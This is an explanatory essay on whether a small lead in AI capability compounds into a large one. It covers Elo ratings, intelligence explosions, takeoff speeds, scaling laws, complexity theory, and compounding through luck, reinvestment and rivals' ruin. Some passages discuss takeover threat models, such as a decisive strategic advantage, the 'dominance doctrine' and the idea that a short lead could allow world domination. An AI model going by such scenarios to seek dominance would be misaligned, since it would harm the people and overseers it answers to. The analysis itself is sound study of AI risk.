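# Whether a small lead in AI capability compounds into a large one

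## What a lead is, and two ways it can compound

In debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a lead is the advantage in capability that one AI system has over another, or that the company or government behind it has over its rivals. Some people who study the subject expect a small lead to stay small or fade, because each further gain in intelligence is harder to achieve than the last. Others expect its benefits to accumulate over millions of decisions. A stronger claim is that the leader will use its advantage to improve faster than anyone else, until nobody can catch up.

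If two AI systems that differ in capability by 1% start work on the same day, how far apart will their results be after ten years?

The effect of a 1% lead after ten years depends on what it is 1% of, even if neither system gets better at its job. If the better system gets through 1% more work each week, it will have done 1% more in total, and its rival will need about five extra weeks to catch up. If the two bid against each other for contracts a thousand times a day, and the better system wins 51 of every 100 bids, it will finish the decade 73,000 contracts ahead. If each system runs a fund and reinvests all its gains, the lead compounds. A fund that grows by a factor 1% larger than its rival's each year ends up about 10% bigger. If the factor is 1% larger each week, the fund ends up about 177 times as big, because 1.01 to the power of 520 is roughly 177.

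The jump from 10% to 177-fold comes entirely from the number of rounds, so an AI system's time at work is better measured by its operating life than by calendar years. Operating life is the total span of decisions made by the system, its copies and its successors, and it grows faster when the system runs faster. A fast system running in many copies could make more decisions in a week than a person makes in a career.

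### Resources, capability and results

Diminishing returns means that each additional unit of input yields less output than the one before. The term means little unless we specify the input and output, and people arguing about AI often confuse two pairs. In the first, the input is resources, such as computing power and data, and the output is capability, which is what a system is able to do. In the second, the input is capability and the output is results in the world, such as profits, discoveries and battles won. Returns from resources to capability can diminish steeply even while returns from capability to results rise.

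There is strong evidence that adding resources brings diminishing returns in capability. Language models learn by predicting text, and their "test loss" measures how badly they predict text they have not seen. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that in measurements OpenAI published in 2020, halving the loss took about a million times as much computing power, which is a very poor return if loss is what matters.

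But loss is only one scale, and these arguments depend heavily on the choice of scale. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) notes in *The Singularity* that if intelligence explodes on one measure, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it does not. Likewise, a curve that flattens on one scale climbs on another, and we can't tell from the numbers alone which scale is right. To find out whether a gain in capability is small, we have to look at its effects.

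In *Three Observations*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it, while the social and economic value of a steady rise in intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". Suppose every tenfold increase in spending adds one unit of capability. If each unit multiplies the value of the results by ten, ten times the money buys ten times the value. If each unit multiplies value by more than ten, the return on money rises even as each unit of capability costs more. Altman gives no measurement for the super-exponential part, and he runs a company that depends on investors believing it. The logic is still sound, because logarithmic returns in capability don't determine the returns in value.

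There are milder reasons to expect increasing returns in parts of the second link. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) suggest that fairly small performance improvements might "unlock" valuable or risky capabilities. A system that barely finishes a job may be worth far more than one that almost finishes it.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is mentioned in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 8*, rejects the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Chalmers leaves room for the same doubt. He separates the capacity that compounds, perhaps skill at programming, from the capacities people care about, such as doing science, making weapons or being happy. He thinks it is a substantive question, for each of these, whether an explosion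 in programming skill would also increase it.

### Three measures of a lead

Even with an agreed definition of capability, a lead can be measured in at least three ways. A lead in time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. A lead as a ratio is the leader's capability divided by the follower's at the same moment. A lead can also be measured as the share of contests the leader wins, with a draw counting as half a win.

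A lead can shrink in time while growing in capability. If two systems double in capability every year and the follower is a year behind, the leader is twice as capable. If progress later speeds up so that capability doubles every three months, and the follower cuts its delay to six months, the leader is four times as capable.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of leader and follower | 20 and 10 | 400 and 100 |
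| Lead in time | 1 year | 6 months |
| Lead as a ratio | 2 | 4 |
| Leader's share of contests, if wins are in proportion to capability | 67% | 80% |
| Leader's share of points on an easy quiz | 52.5% | 50.4% |

On the quiz, a system with capability 20 gets one question in 20 wrong, a system with capability 400 gets one in 400 wrong, and the two split the point whenever both are right or both are wrong. By the later date, both systems answer nearly everything correctly, so they split nearly every point. The follower is catching up if the lead is measured in time, but falling behind if it is measured as a ratio of capabilities. The shares of contests won depend on the contest. All of these measurements are correct, so anyone who says "the gap is closing" needs to specify which one they mean.

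How much a lead in time is worth depends on how fast the field moves. In an essay on the AI Impacts website, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) judges that a great power thirty years ahead of the others in the industrial era could have taken over the world. If AI brings change 10 to 100 times as fast, he reasons, a lead of between three years and about four months should be worth as much. He later wrote, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that one of the essay's key arguments had an important flaw. His rough conversion is simple division, but it starts from a historical judgement that is open to argument.

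### The Elo rating

The share of contests won has a well-developed mathematics, which comes from chess. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a system that gives each player a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will do against each other. If d is the first player's rating minus the second's, the first player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

When d is 0, the expected score is 50%. A difference of 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%, or odds of ten to one. Winning 51 times in 100, as in the bidding example, corresponds to a difference of about 7 points, which is tiny in chess.

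The course notes for the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) show where the formula comes from. Imagine a struggle in which each side makes a good move with its own fixed probability, p for the first player and q for the second. If both move well, or both move badly, the struggle goes on. It ends when one moves well and the other badly. The first player's chance of winning is then

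p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

This is simpler in terms of odds, because the first player's odds of winning equal p/(1 − p) divided by q/(1 − q). Ratings are logarithms of those odds, so dividing the odds becomes subtracting the ratings, and only the difference between the ratings matters. Two players rated 1,400 and 1,200 have the same chances against each other as two rated 2,800 and 2,600. The 400 was chosen for convenience, because American chess officials already treated 200 points as the width of a class of players, and Elo wanted a one-class advantage to mean roughly three wins in four.

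The derivation also shows that the effect of a one-percentage-point gap depends on how good both players are. A player who makes good moves 51% of the time wins 51% of these struggles against one who makes them 50% of the time. At 99% against 98%, the better player wins 67%, because they make half as many mistakes as their opponent.

A difference in ratings can be expressed as a ratio. The chess site Lichess explains the formula by giving each player a "quality", 10 raised to the power of rating/400, and dividing the expected game points in proportion to quality. A player with twice the opponent's quality is rated about 120 points higher and is expected to score two thirds of the game points, as in the table. A player with four times the quality is rated about 240 points higher.

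### Accumulating edge and growing edge

An edge is a small advantage in each decision, step or contest, such as winning 51% of bids instead of 50%. It can compound in two ways, and much of the disagreement about AI comes from failing to distinguish them.

With an accumulating edge, the advantage stays the same size while the gap in results keeps growing. On a roulette wheel with a single zero, the house keeps about 2.7% of what players stake. That edge stays the same from year to year, but the casino's total winnings from it keep growing. The two funds at the start are another example. One becomes 177 times the size of the other because its winnings go back into the fund, while the skill of the system running it never changes.

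With a growing edge, the leader uses its advantage to improve faster than its rivals, so the gap widens. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap again starts at 7 Elo points but doubles every year. After five years it is 224 points, and the leader wins 78% of the contests. After ten it is over 7,000 points, and the follower almost never wins. If the gap had stayed at 7 points, the leader would still be winning 51% of contests in the tenth year, though it would have large accumulated winnings.

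An accumulating edge requires only repeated contests and a rival that fails to close the gap, not an intelligence explosion or a self-improving machine. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* relies on edges of this kind to argue that small advantages can become crushing ones. A growing edge also requires a feedback loop in which being ahead helps the leader get further ahead. Researchers try to measure this loop with models of feedback in AI research.

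### Intelligence explosions and takeoff

The statistician I. J. Good described the best-known version of such a loop. In 1959, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he wrote that a capable enough machine could start designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He gave the idea its usual form in a 1965 paper, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design still better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

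"Unquestionably" was too strong, because the argument depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: more intelligent systems must be proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. In his example of how this might fail, a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each generation would improve on the last, but the total gain over the starting system would level off at about 21% rather than explode.

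An intelligence explosion is also narrower than a general speedup. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) contrasts it with economist Robin Hanson's model of an economy run by software copies of human brains. That economy might double in size every few months without containing any mind smarter than the smartest human.

Good was also comparing machines with people, not with rival machines. Two companies could go through an intelligence explosion side by side. The loop widens the leader's edge only if the leader gets the gains sooner than everyone else or gets more of them. An edge can also grow without an explosion, because a company that improves slightly faster than its competitors every year pulls further ahead even if overall progress never speeds up.

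The passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI is called takeoff. A fast takeoff lasts days to months and a slow one years or decades, though writers draw the lines differently. According to Katja Grace's summary *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom calls a takeoff "fast" if it takes minutes to days, "moderate" if it takes months or years, and "slow" if it takes longer, up to centuries. Some writers instead use the words for the shape of the curve, so that "slow" means gradual and "fast" means sudden. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that in this sense, oddly, AI is further along at every moment of a slow takeoff than in a fast one, because the gradual curve starts rising earlier.

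Takeoff speed matters to a lead mainly because it determines how large a capability gap a given lead in time produces. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. A company six months behind would ordinarily have an older product, but in Aschenbrenner's scenario it may have nothing that can compete.

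The most extreme version of that worry is that one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for superiority great enough to let it dominate all others if it chooses. Amadori and colleagues call the view that the first actor to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will have this advantage the "dominance doctrine".

A winner-take-all contest works differently, although the two often appear together. In such a contest, a slight lead brings all or nearly all of the reward without having to grow first. A candidate with 50.1% of the vote in a two-way race takes the whole seat, and an inventor who files a patent a day early can shut out a rival with the same invention.

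## The view that diminishing returns keep advantages small

Most sceptics about runaway AI accept that machines will keep getting better. They object that if each step up in intelligence takes far more resources than the one before, a system that gets slightly ahead can't use its advantage to get much further ahead.

### Naam's square-root rule

Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer and technology forecaster, made this argument in two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. Hertling (2014) praised the posts and tried to rebut them in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*. Naam starts from chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since chemists began using computers in the 1950s, yet they still can't work out exactly how a system with more than a few electrons behaves. Even their fastest approximate methods need four times as much computation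 when the system doubles in size.

Suppose that designing a mind twice as intelligent takes four times the work. The intelligence a designer can produce then grows only with the square root of the designer's own intelligence. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Naam's original conclusion that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team behind it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. If the team has an intelligence of 1 and the AI has an intelligence of 2, the AI can do twice the team's work. That is enough to design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41, which is about 70% of the AI's own intelligence.

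This calculation mistakenly assumes that a team of intelligence 1 can build only a mind of intelligence 1, when the team has just built one of intelligence 2. Naam gives better figures in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, a revised version of the first post. An AI with twice the team's ability can build a mind √2 times as good as the one the team built. That mind has an intelligence of 2.83, about 40% higher than the AI that built it. It can build a successor only 19% better than itself, and that successor can manage only a 9% improvement. The series levels off at 4, twice the intelligence of the first AI.

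The height of that ceiling depends on how steeply the difficulty rises. If the work needed to build an AI grows as its intelligence raised to the power k, the series levels off at 2^(1/(k−1)) times the first AI's intelligence. That is 1.4 times when k is 3, and 1,024 times when k is 1.1, meaning that doubling the intelligence takes 2.14 times the work. Naam is right that almost any faster-than-linear rise in difficulty rules out endless growth in this model, but the gain before growth stops can still be very large.

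The model also requires every AI to design its successor from scratch. If designers could build on earlier work, the same square law would not cap intelligence. Going from intelligence I to I + 1 would take about 2I units of extra work, and a mind of intelligence I does I units in each period. Intelligence would therefore grow linearly, by about half a unit per period, which is still well short of an explosion.

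### Growth barely faster than a straight line

Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) made nearly the same argument using chess. Its January 2018 post *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* opened a series on the growth rate of machine intelligence and ruled out literally infinite growth. In the second post, CITP considered what growth might look like instead. Chess programs' Elo ratings had climbed in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while the computing power behind them grew exponentially and their algorithms improved at a similar pace.

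If designing machines is like playing chess, an AI's speed of improvement goes with the logarithm of its intelligence:

dI/dt = log I

Here I is intelligence and t is time. If the logarithm is base 10 and time is in years, an AI with an intelligence of 10 improves by 1 unit a year. At 100 it improves by 2 units a year, and at 1,000,000 by only 6. Getting from 10 to 100 takes about 55 years, and getting from 100 to 1,000 takes another 340. Over a long time T, intelligence grows roughly as T log T. If the rate of improvement were proportional to intelligence instead, the AI at 1,000,000 would improve 100,000 times as fast as the AI at 10.

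The comparison with chess is weaker than it looks, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. A program that gains 400 points every decade multiplies its odds against any fixed opponent by ten each time. If an AI's research speed scales with something like those odds rather than with the rating, the logarithm drops out and growth could be much faster. Princeton CITP finds chess-like returns in machine design "very plausible" but accepts that nobody can know for sure, and places the burden of proof on people who expect an explosion. That is a reasonable answer to Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but it doesn't establish that one wouldn't.

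### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen used the term "complexity brake" for the idea that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. In the 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert applies this idea to the companies that train language models. He agrees that AI systems now help build their successors, but he expects friction to offset much of the gain, so that in hindsight progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

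Part of that friction arises because AI can automate only a narrow range of work. Lambert argues that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) are good at lowering a single number such as test loss, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. He says that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful product, is in the last 1–3% of performance.

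Adding more agents brings diminishing returns. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, says that if workers can share only 90% of a job, no number of them can finish it more than ten times as fast, because the other 10% takes as long as before. For Lambert, the part that agents can't share includes the time experiments take and the intuition of a few top researchers. He writes that one person can usefully direct three or four agents, but that few people could think of 300 tasks a day to give them.

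Diminishing returns also appear in other sciences. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Mukunda wrote after OpenAI's models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. He thinks such successes come first in fields with fast, clear feedback, so the problems that remain are those where intelligence helps less. A cure for cancer, for example, needs experiments on living systems that take years to respond.

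The history of chips only partly supports the sceptics' conclusion. Naam's favourite example of a superhuman intelligence working on its own improvement is Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. He points out that there was no takeoff because the time per doubling stayed roughly constant, but a constant doubling time is still exponential growth. According to Princeton CITP, computing power grew about ten-billion-fold over several decades, even though each doubling was harder than the last. The industry kept up the pace by adding researchers, which an AI company can also do as long as it can pay for them or for the computers to replace them.

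### Chollet's ball

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring AI's capabilities, argues that intelligence itself has a limit. In posts from March 2026, which the economics writer Noah Smith discusses on his blog Noahpinion, Chollet describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". By this he means that intelligence is how efficiently a system turns experience into knowledge that works in new situations, and that this efficiency has a maximum. He compares raising intelligence to smoothing a ball. Once the ball is "already pretty damn spherical", further work hardly changes it. He doesn't think individual people have reached the bound. He also accepts that machines have greater speed and memory, but he thinks people can get most of those benefits from external tools.

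Smith connects this to a prediction by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They cite "irreducible error", the error that chance makes unavoidable for every forecaster. If chance limits all forecasters to 80% accuracy, a team with 78% accuracy can trail the best by at most two percentage points.

Towell replies in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that how close people come to the ceiling on intelligence depends on the kind of problem. People can hold only about seven things in mind at once, which suits the problems their ancestors faced but not protein folding. Thousands of parts of the molecule affect one another together, and taking notes doesn't help anyone see them all at once. Smith takes the ceiling seriously, but he suggests that nature may contain regularities that are too diffuse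 for any person to grasp and that AI could still exploit.

If Chollet is right, a leader and a follower will eventually make decisions of almost equal quality. The leader could still make far more of them, because a limit on decision quality doesn't limit how fast its AI runs or how many copies it can run.

### The cost of lowering the loss

The sceptics' most striking numbers come from OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the resources that went into it. In his essay on them for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. The computing power C needed for an accuracy a is then

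C = k × a^20

where k is a constant. Halving the loss doubles the accuracy, so it multiplies the computing power by 2^20, or about a million. It also takes about 2,000 times the data, because the exponent for data is 11. Better algorithms reduce k, by a factor of about three each year on the estimate Ord uses, but leave the exponent alone.

Later measurements have mostly confirmed that returns diminish steeply. A 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues found slightly worse returns. In 2024 OpenAI showed that its o1 model could also improve by computing for longer before answering, but steady gains on a mathematics test again took exponentially more computing. More recently, Naam (2026) reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per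 researcher.

Over the same period, though, the models gained abilities that the loss figures didn't indicate. Mukunda notes that the Navier–Stokes result came three years after OpenAI was saying its models were good at grade-school mathematics. Ord isn't reassured by the steep costs either. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he warns that AI systems that improve themselves might be extremely dangerous, partly because they would speed up the creation of risks more than efforts to reduce them.

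Naam now relies more on measurements of AI research than on the analogy with chemistry. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, and he sees no signs of acceleration so far.

Newer evidence counts against Naam on that last point. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a November report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the speedup to AI assistance. The estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic, which commissioned the report, redacted the most useful evidence. Even if METR is right, doubling the pace is far from runaway improvement, so Naam's main claim could still be true.

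### The eight-step argument

Some sceptics go further and appeal to computational complexity theory, the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. There are 181,440 possible routes through ten cities and about 60 quadrillion through twenty. The problem belongs to a large family, called "NP-hard", for which nobody has a method that is both fast and exact in every case.

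Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs the argument in eight steps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are in difficult classes like this one.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the problems are small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger problems than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
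6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has only small consequences, all of them together do too.
8. So the arrival of intelligent AI agents will have only small consequences in total.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but considers each of the first five steps questionable or false.

The first step is flawed because the hardest version of a problem is often not the version people need to solve. Complexity results of this kind usually concern methods that find the exact best answer in every case, and people can often do without that guarantee. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Engineers can also change the problem, for instance by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor so that robots can always determine their location. AlphaFold,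 an AI system, has largely solved protein folding, one of Naam's own examples of a hard problem. It predicts protein structures without solving the underlying physics exactly.

Naam acknowledges that chemists use approximations but warns that an approximate answer may be wrong, which matters for an AI redesigning itself. Approximation also supports the sceptics' case in a way that Gwern's reply leaves out. If an ordinary planner can get within 0.05% of the best route, the task is feasible, but a brilliant planner can beat the ordinary one by at most 0.05%.

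Steps 2 and 3 depend heavily on the kind of difficulty a task has. Suppose one system has 1,000 times the computing power of another and the same amount of time.

| How the work grows with size n | What 1,000 times the computing power buys |
|---|---|
| In proportion to n | A problem 1,000 times as large |
| As n² | A problem 32 times as large |
| As n^20, like accuracy in the 2020 scaling laws | 1.4 times as much |
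| As 2^n | A problem with 10 more items |

Step 3 holds in the last two rows and fails in the first two. Complexity theory deliberately ignores constant factors, such as the speed of the hardware and the efficiency of the program, which can make one agent thousands of times faster than another on the same problem. Even where extra speed doesn't let a system solve larger problems, a system 1,000 times as fast finishes in a day what takes its rival nearly three years.

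An AI or its owner can also add resources. Naam's second post assumes a fixed amount of computing power, apart from improvements the AI makes to its own hardware. Ord cites estimates that the computing power used for training grew about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms raised the effective growth to about twelvefold. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes between five and six years. This growth answers the claim that progress must stall, at least while the money and electricity last, but it doesn't give the leader an advantage over rivals who can buy the same chips.

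The simplest reply to Naam's original 70% figure is that an AI can copy itself. As Gwern points out, it can produce a successor 100% as intelligent as itself for almost nothing, then run as many copies as the hardware allows. In his October 2026 article, Naam answers that copies add speed more than intelligence. Many agents finish a job sooner, but their gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. The Navier–Stokes solution, which OpenAI produced with a swarm of about 10,000 agents, shows that a large team can solve a very hard problem, but we can't tell from it how well a hundred agents would have done with more time. The speed that Naam concedes is also valuable in itself, since a faster system can make more decisions over its operating life.

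Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued from the same theory that because some mathematical problems will always be hard or impossible for computers, people who push forward the boundary of such problems "need never fear for lack of work", at least for now. Gwern objected that chess and Go are also hard in this sense, yet machines already beat everyone at them. The AI proofs of 2026 have undermined Myhrvold's conclusion. Besides Navier–Stokes, Smith lists the Jacobian conjecture, which an AI model disproved after it had been open for 87 years. The theorems Myhrvold had in mind still hold, but they limit human mathematicians as much as machines.

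### What a unit of capability is worth

Despite all of these replies, capability is still very expensive to improve. On the 2020 curve, ten times the computing power raises accuracy by only 12%. Like Altman, Ord thinks financial returns might rise much faster than technical scores. He says that if they rose faster than costs, we should expect a few companies to each invest as much as they can.

We can't determine from the scaling laws or complexity theory whether a 12% improvement is worth ten times the spending. Steps 4 and 5 of the argument rest on the assumption that it isn't. Gwern rejects both steps because small advantages can decide contests and their effects can accumulate.

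## Small edges add up over a long operating life

Even if the best AI is only slightly better than its rivals at any one task, its lead may still matter. To conclude that it won't, sceptics also need steps 4 and 5 of their argument: slightly better work earns only a slightly greater reward, and slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run. *Complexity no Bar to AI* answers both steps with everyday cases. An athlete wins a race by a fraction of a second, an investor who earns an extra 1% a year gains a billionaire's fortune, and a chess player who chooses slightly better moves wins almost every game.

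The cases Gwern lists work in different ways. A prize can go to whoever comes first, however narrowly. Over many decisions, luck can average out until the result depends on skill. Gains can multiply when their owner reinvests them. A contest can go on until one side has nothing left. These mechanisms depend on different conditions, so an edge that is very useful in one setting can be useless in another.

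### Prizes for coming first

Suppose two companies each need about 1,000 days to develop the same drug, and only the first to finish gets the patent. If one works 1% faster, it should finish about ten days earlier. If delays and lucky breaks typically move each company's finishing date by ten days, the faster company gets the patent 76% of the time. If they typically move it by 100 days, the faster company gets it only 53% of the time. A prize for coming first therefore magnifies a small edge only when luck has little effect on the finishing dates.

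Thin profit margins can have a similar effect. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of a shipping company that removes the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its planning. If the company makes $3 on $100 of revenue, cutting its $97 of costs by 1.5% raises profit by nearly half, to about $4.46. But if planners are already within 0.05% of the best possible plan, as with the record tour of 1.9 million cities, perfect planning would add less than 2% to profit. The advantage also lasts only until rivals plan equally well.

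Gwern's broadest reply to step 4 is a comparison of animal brains. A mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly but is hardly 284 times as clever, and a person has 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron presumably brought diminishing returns, yet humans, unlike cats, remade the planet. This is good evidence that gains can have enormous consequences even when returns diminish steeply. It is weaker evidence about small leads, because these differences are more than a hundredfold. Neuron counts are also a poor guide to power, since elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, which Gwern attributes to the demands of their large bodies.

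### How luck averages out

Suppose two AI systems compete over a long series of decisions, and the better one has a 51% chance of winning each. After 100 decisions it is two wins ahead on average, but luck typically shifts the lead by about ten wins in either direction, so the better system is ahead only 58% of the time, counting a tie as half.

| Decisions | Average lead, in wins minus losses | Typical swing from luck | Chance that the better system is ahead |
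|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 32 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | Almost 100% |

The average lead grows in proportion to the number of decisions, n, while the swing from luck grows only with the square root of n. The lead divided by the swing is therefore 0.02 × √n, which passes 1 after 2,500 decisions and keeps rising. A system with half the edge needs four times as many decisions to be equally likely to finish ahead.

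*Complexity no Bar to AI* applies this kind of reasoning to a chess match. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, had a peak Elo rating of about 2882. Komodo, which Gwern took to be the top program of 2016, was rated 3358. By the Elo formula, this 476-point difference gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game.

Gwern treats this as a 94% chance that Komodo wins each game, which leaves Carlsen with 6%. Carlsen would need to win at least three games out of five to take a match, so Komodo would win about 99.8% of matches.

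But expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it isn't a win rate. A score of 0.94 could mean 94 wins and 6 losses in 100 games, or 88 wins, 12 draws and no losses. Correcting this strengthens Gwern's conclusion. If Komodo won 88% of its games and drew the rest, it would fail to win a five-game match only when all five games were draws, about once in 40,000 matches.

A bigger weakness of the example is that Komodo's edge is already large. A player with a 51% chance of winning each game wins only 51.9% of five-game matches, so playing five games adds very little to a small edge. The comparison also assumes that human and computer ratings are on the same scale, although chess programs get their ratings mostly by playing one another.

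In board games, a small edge on each move adds up over the game. Gwern cites research by Choi and colleagues, which found that professional Go players lose about 1.2 percentage points of winning probability with each move. Two professionals make similar mistakes, so their losses roughly cancel. Against an opponent who made no mistakes, a professional would fall from a 50% chance of winning to zero in about 42 moves, well before the end of a normal game. Tyler Cowen's book *Average Is Over*, which Gwern also quotes, says that in chess, even a top grandmaster is usually doing well if 55% of his moves match the ones the program Rybka prefers.

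### Reinvested gains and ruined rivals

When luck averages out, the leader becomes more certain to be ahead, but its lead grows only linearly. With reinvestment, the lead grows exponentially. If two investors start with equal wealth and one's grows by a factor 1% larger each year, that investor will be 2.7 times as rich as the other after 100 years and about 21,000 times as rich after 1,000 years. Gwern's main reply to step 5 is that it ignores this compounding.

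A trading system that reinvested its winnings every day would complete the same 1,000 rounds in less than three years. Other investments can't speed up in the same way. An AI that manages farms would still have to wait for the harvest, even if it could think a million times faster than a farmer.

Gains can also multiply within a single piece of work. Gwern suggests that a scientist's output might be the product of motivation, intelligence and creativity, so a weakness in any one limits how much the others help. If there are five such factors, a scientist who is 10% better at each will produce 61% more.

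Even with an edge, an investor has to avoid risking too much at once. A gambler who wins 51% of even-money bets will soon be broke if he stakes everything each time. Staking 2% of his money on each bet gives the fastest typical growth, about 7.4-fold over 10,000 bets. If he regularly stakes more than about 4%, his fortune will typically shrink.

A contest can also continue until one side is ruined. Suppose two gamblers start with 50 units each and bet one unit at a time, and the better gambler wins 51% of the bets. The better gambler's chance of eventually taking everything is

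1 / (1 + (49/51)^50) = 0.88

The contest lasts about 1,900 bets on average. If each gambler starts with only 10 units, the better one wins 60% of the time, because a short run of bad luck can ruin either of them. With 200 units each, the better gambler wins 99.97% of the time.

A temporary edge becomes permanent if it bankrupts a rival, because a bankrupt company can't catch up later, however much its AI would have improved. But starting resources can easily outweigh a small edge. If the better gambler has 10 units and the weaker one has 90, the better gambler wins only 34% of the time, compared with 10% in a fair game. A small company with a slightly better AI could be in the same position against a rich competitor.

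### How long an AI can keep working

All of these results depend on the number of rounds, and an AI could complete a great many. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that a mind running 10% faster than another gains more than an extra month of thinking time every year. He expects the faster mind to outcompete any slower one with the same skills and resources.

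Copying could add much more. Sotala notes that a person usually needs two or three decades before they can do productive work, whereas a new copy of an AI can start almost at once with all the original's skills. Gwern makes the same comparison with Go, where producing a human world champion takes millions of children to choose from and at least 15 years of training, while anyone with the program AlphaZero can copy it to another computer.

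AI systems need not get bored or tired, and they don't age. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an AI 24 hours a day, and each works ten times as fast as a person. If a person works 2,000 hours a year, the copies would together do 438,000 years of human work every year, or about 11,000 forty-year careers.

That total overstates how much the company gains from each extra copy. Sotala cites the economist Robin Hanson's prediction that owners would keep making copies until the last one earned only enough to pay for its hardware. AI companies also often replace their models with newer ones, so software doesn't last forever in practice, even though *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes AlphaGo as "immortal". A long operating life therefore depends on successors inheriting the knowledge, money and customers that earlier models accumulated.

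### Evidence from human lives

The best available evidence on how a lasting mental advantage adds up comes from people. Gottfredson (1997) argues in *Why g matters* that the benefits of general intelligence (g) accumulate over a lifetime, even when each one is small.

In *g, Jobs, and Life*, Gottfredson compares a life to an IQ test. General intelligence has only a weak effect on each answer, which often depends mostly on other things, such as whether the person happens to know a word. Those other influences vary from question to question and tend to cancel out. The effect of general intelligence is always in the same direction, so it adds up and largely determines the total score.

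Her clearest example is Project 100,000, a programme under which the US armed forces accepted recruits with lower test scores than usual during the Vietnam War. Their IQs were around 80 to 85. In the programme's earlier years, 94.6% of them completed basic training, compared with 97.5% of a control group. Their failure rates didn't rise at later stages, but the men had to pass each stage to reach the next. After 18 months, fewer than half of them remained, compared with almost 73% of the control group. Four stages would produce roughly that gap if 84% of the recruits and 92% of the control group passed each one.

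The edge that accumulated here was not tiny. The lower-scoring men's odds of failing basic training were 2.2 times the control group's, and the ratio at other stages was generally between two and four. Gottfredson argues that observers who looked only at the high pass rates for each stage missed how much the difference mattered by the end.

In other human careers, the edge itself seems to grow. *Time is on My Side* (Judge, Klinger and Simon, 2010) followed a large national sample for 28 years and found that income and occupational prestige rose more steeply for people with higher mental ability. This was partly because they got more education and training, moved into more complex jobs, and gained more from each of these. Their initial advantage helped them become better workers, so their success doesn't tell us how far a fixed edge would have taken them.

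Ability may stop distinguishing people near the top of the income scale. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the test scores of 59,000 Swedish conscripts with their later wages. Ability and pay rose together over most of the range, but above €60,000 a year the average score levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the people just below them. The University of Amsterdam (2023) suggested that luck "probably plays a major role", along with social background.

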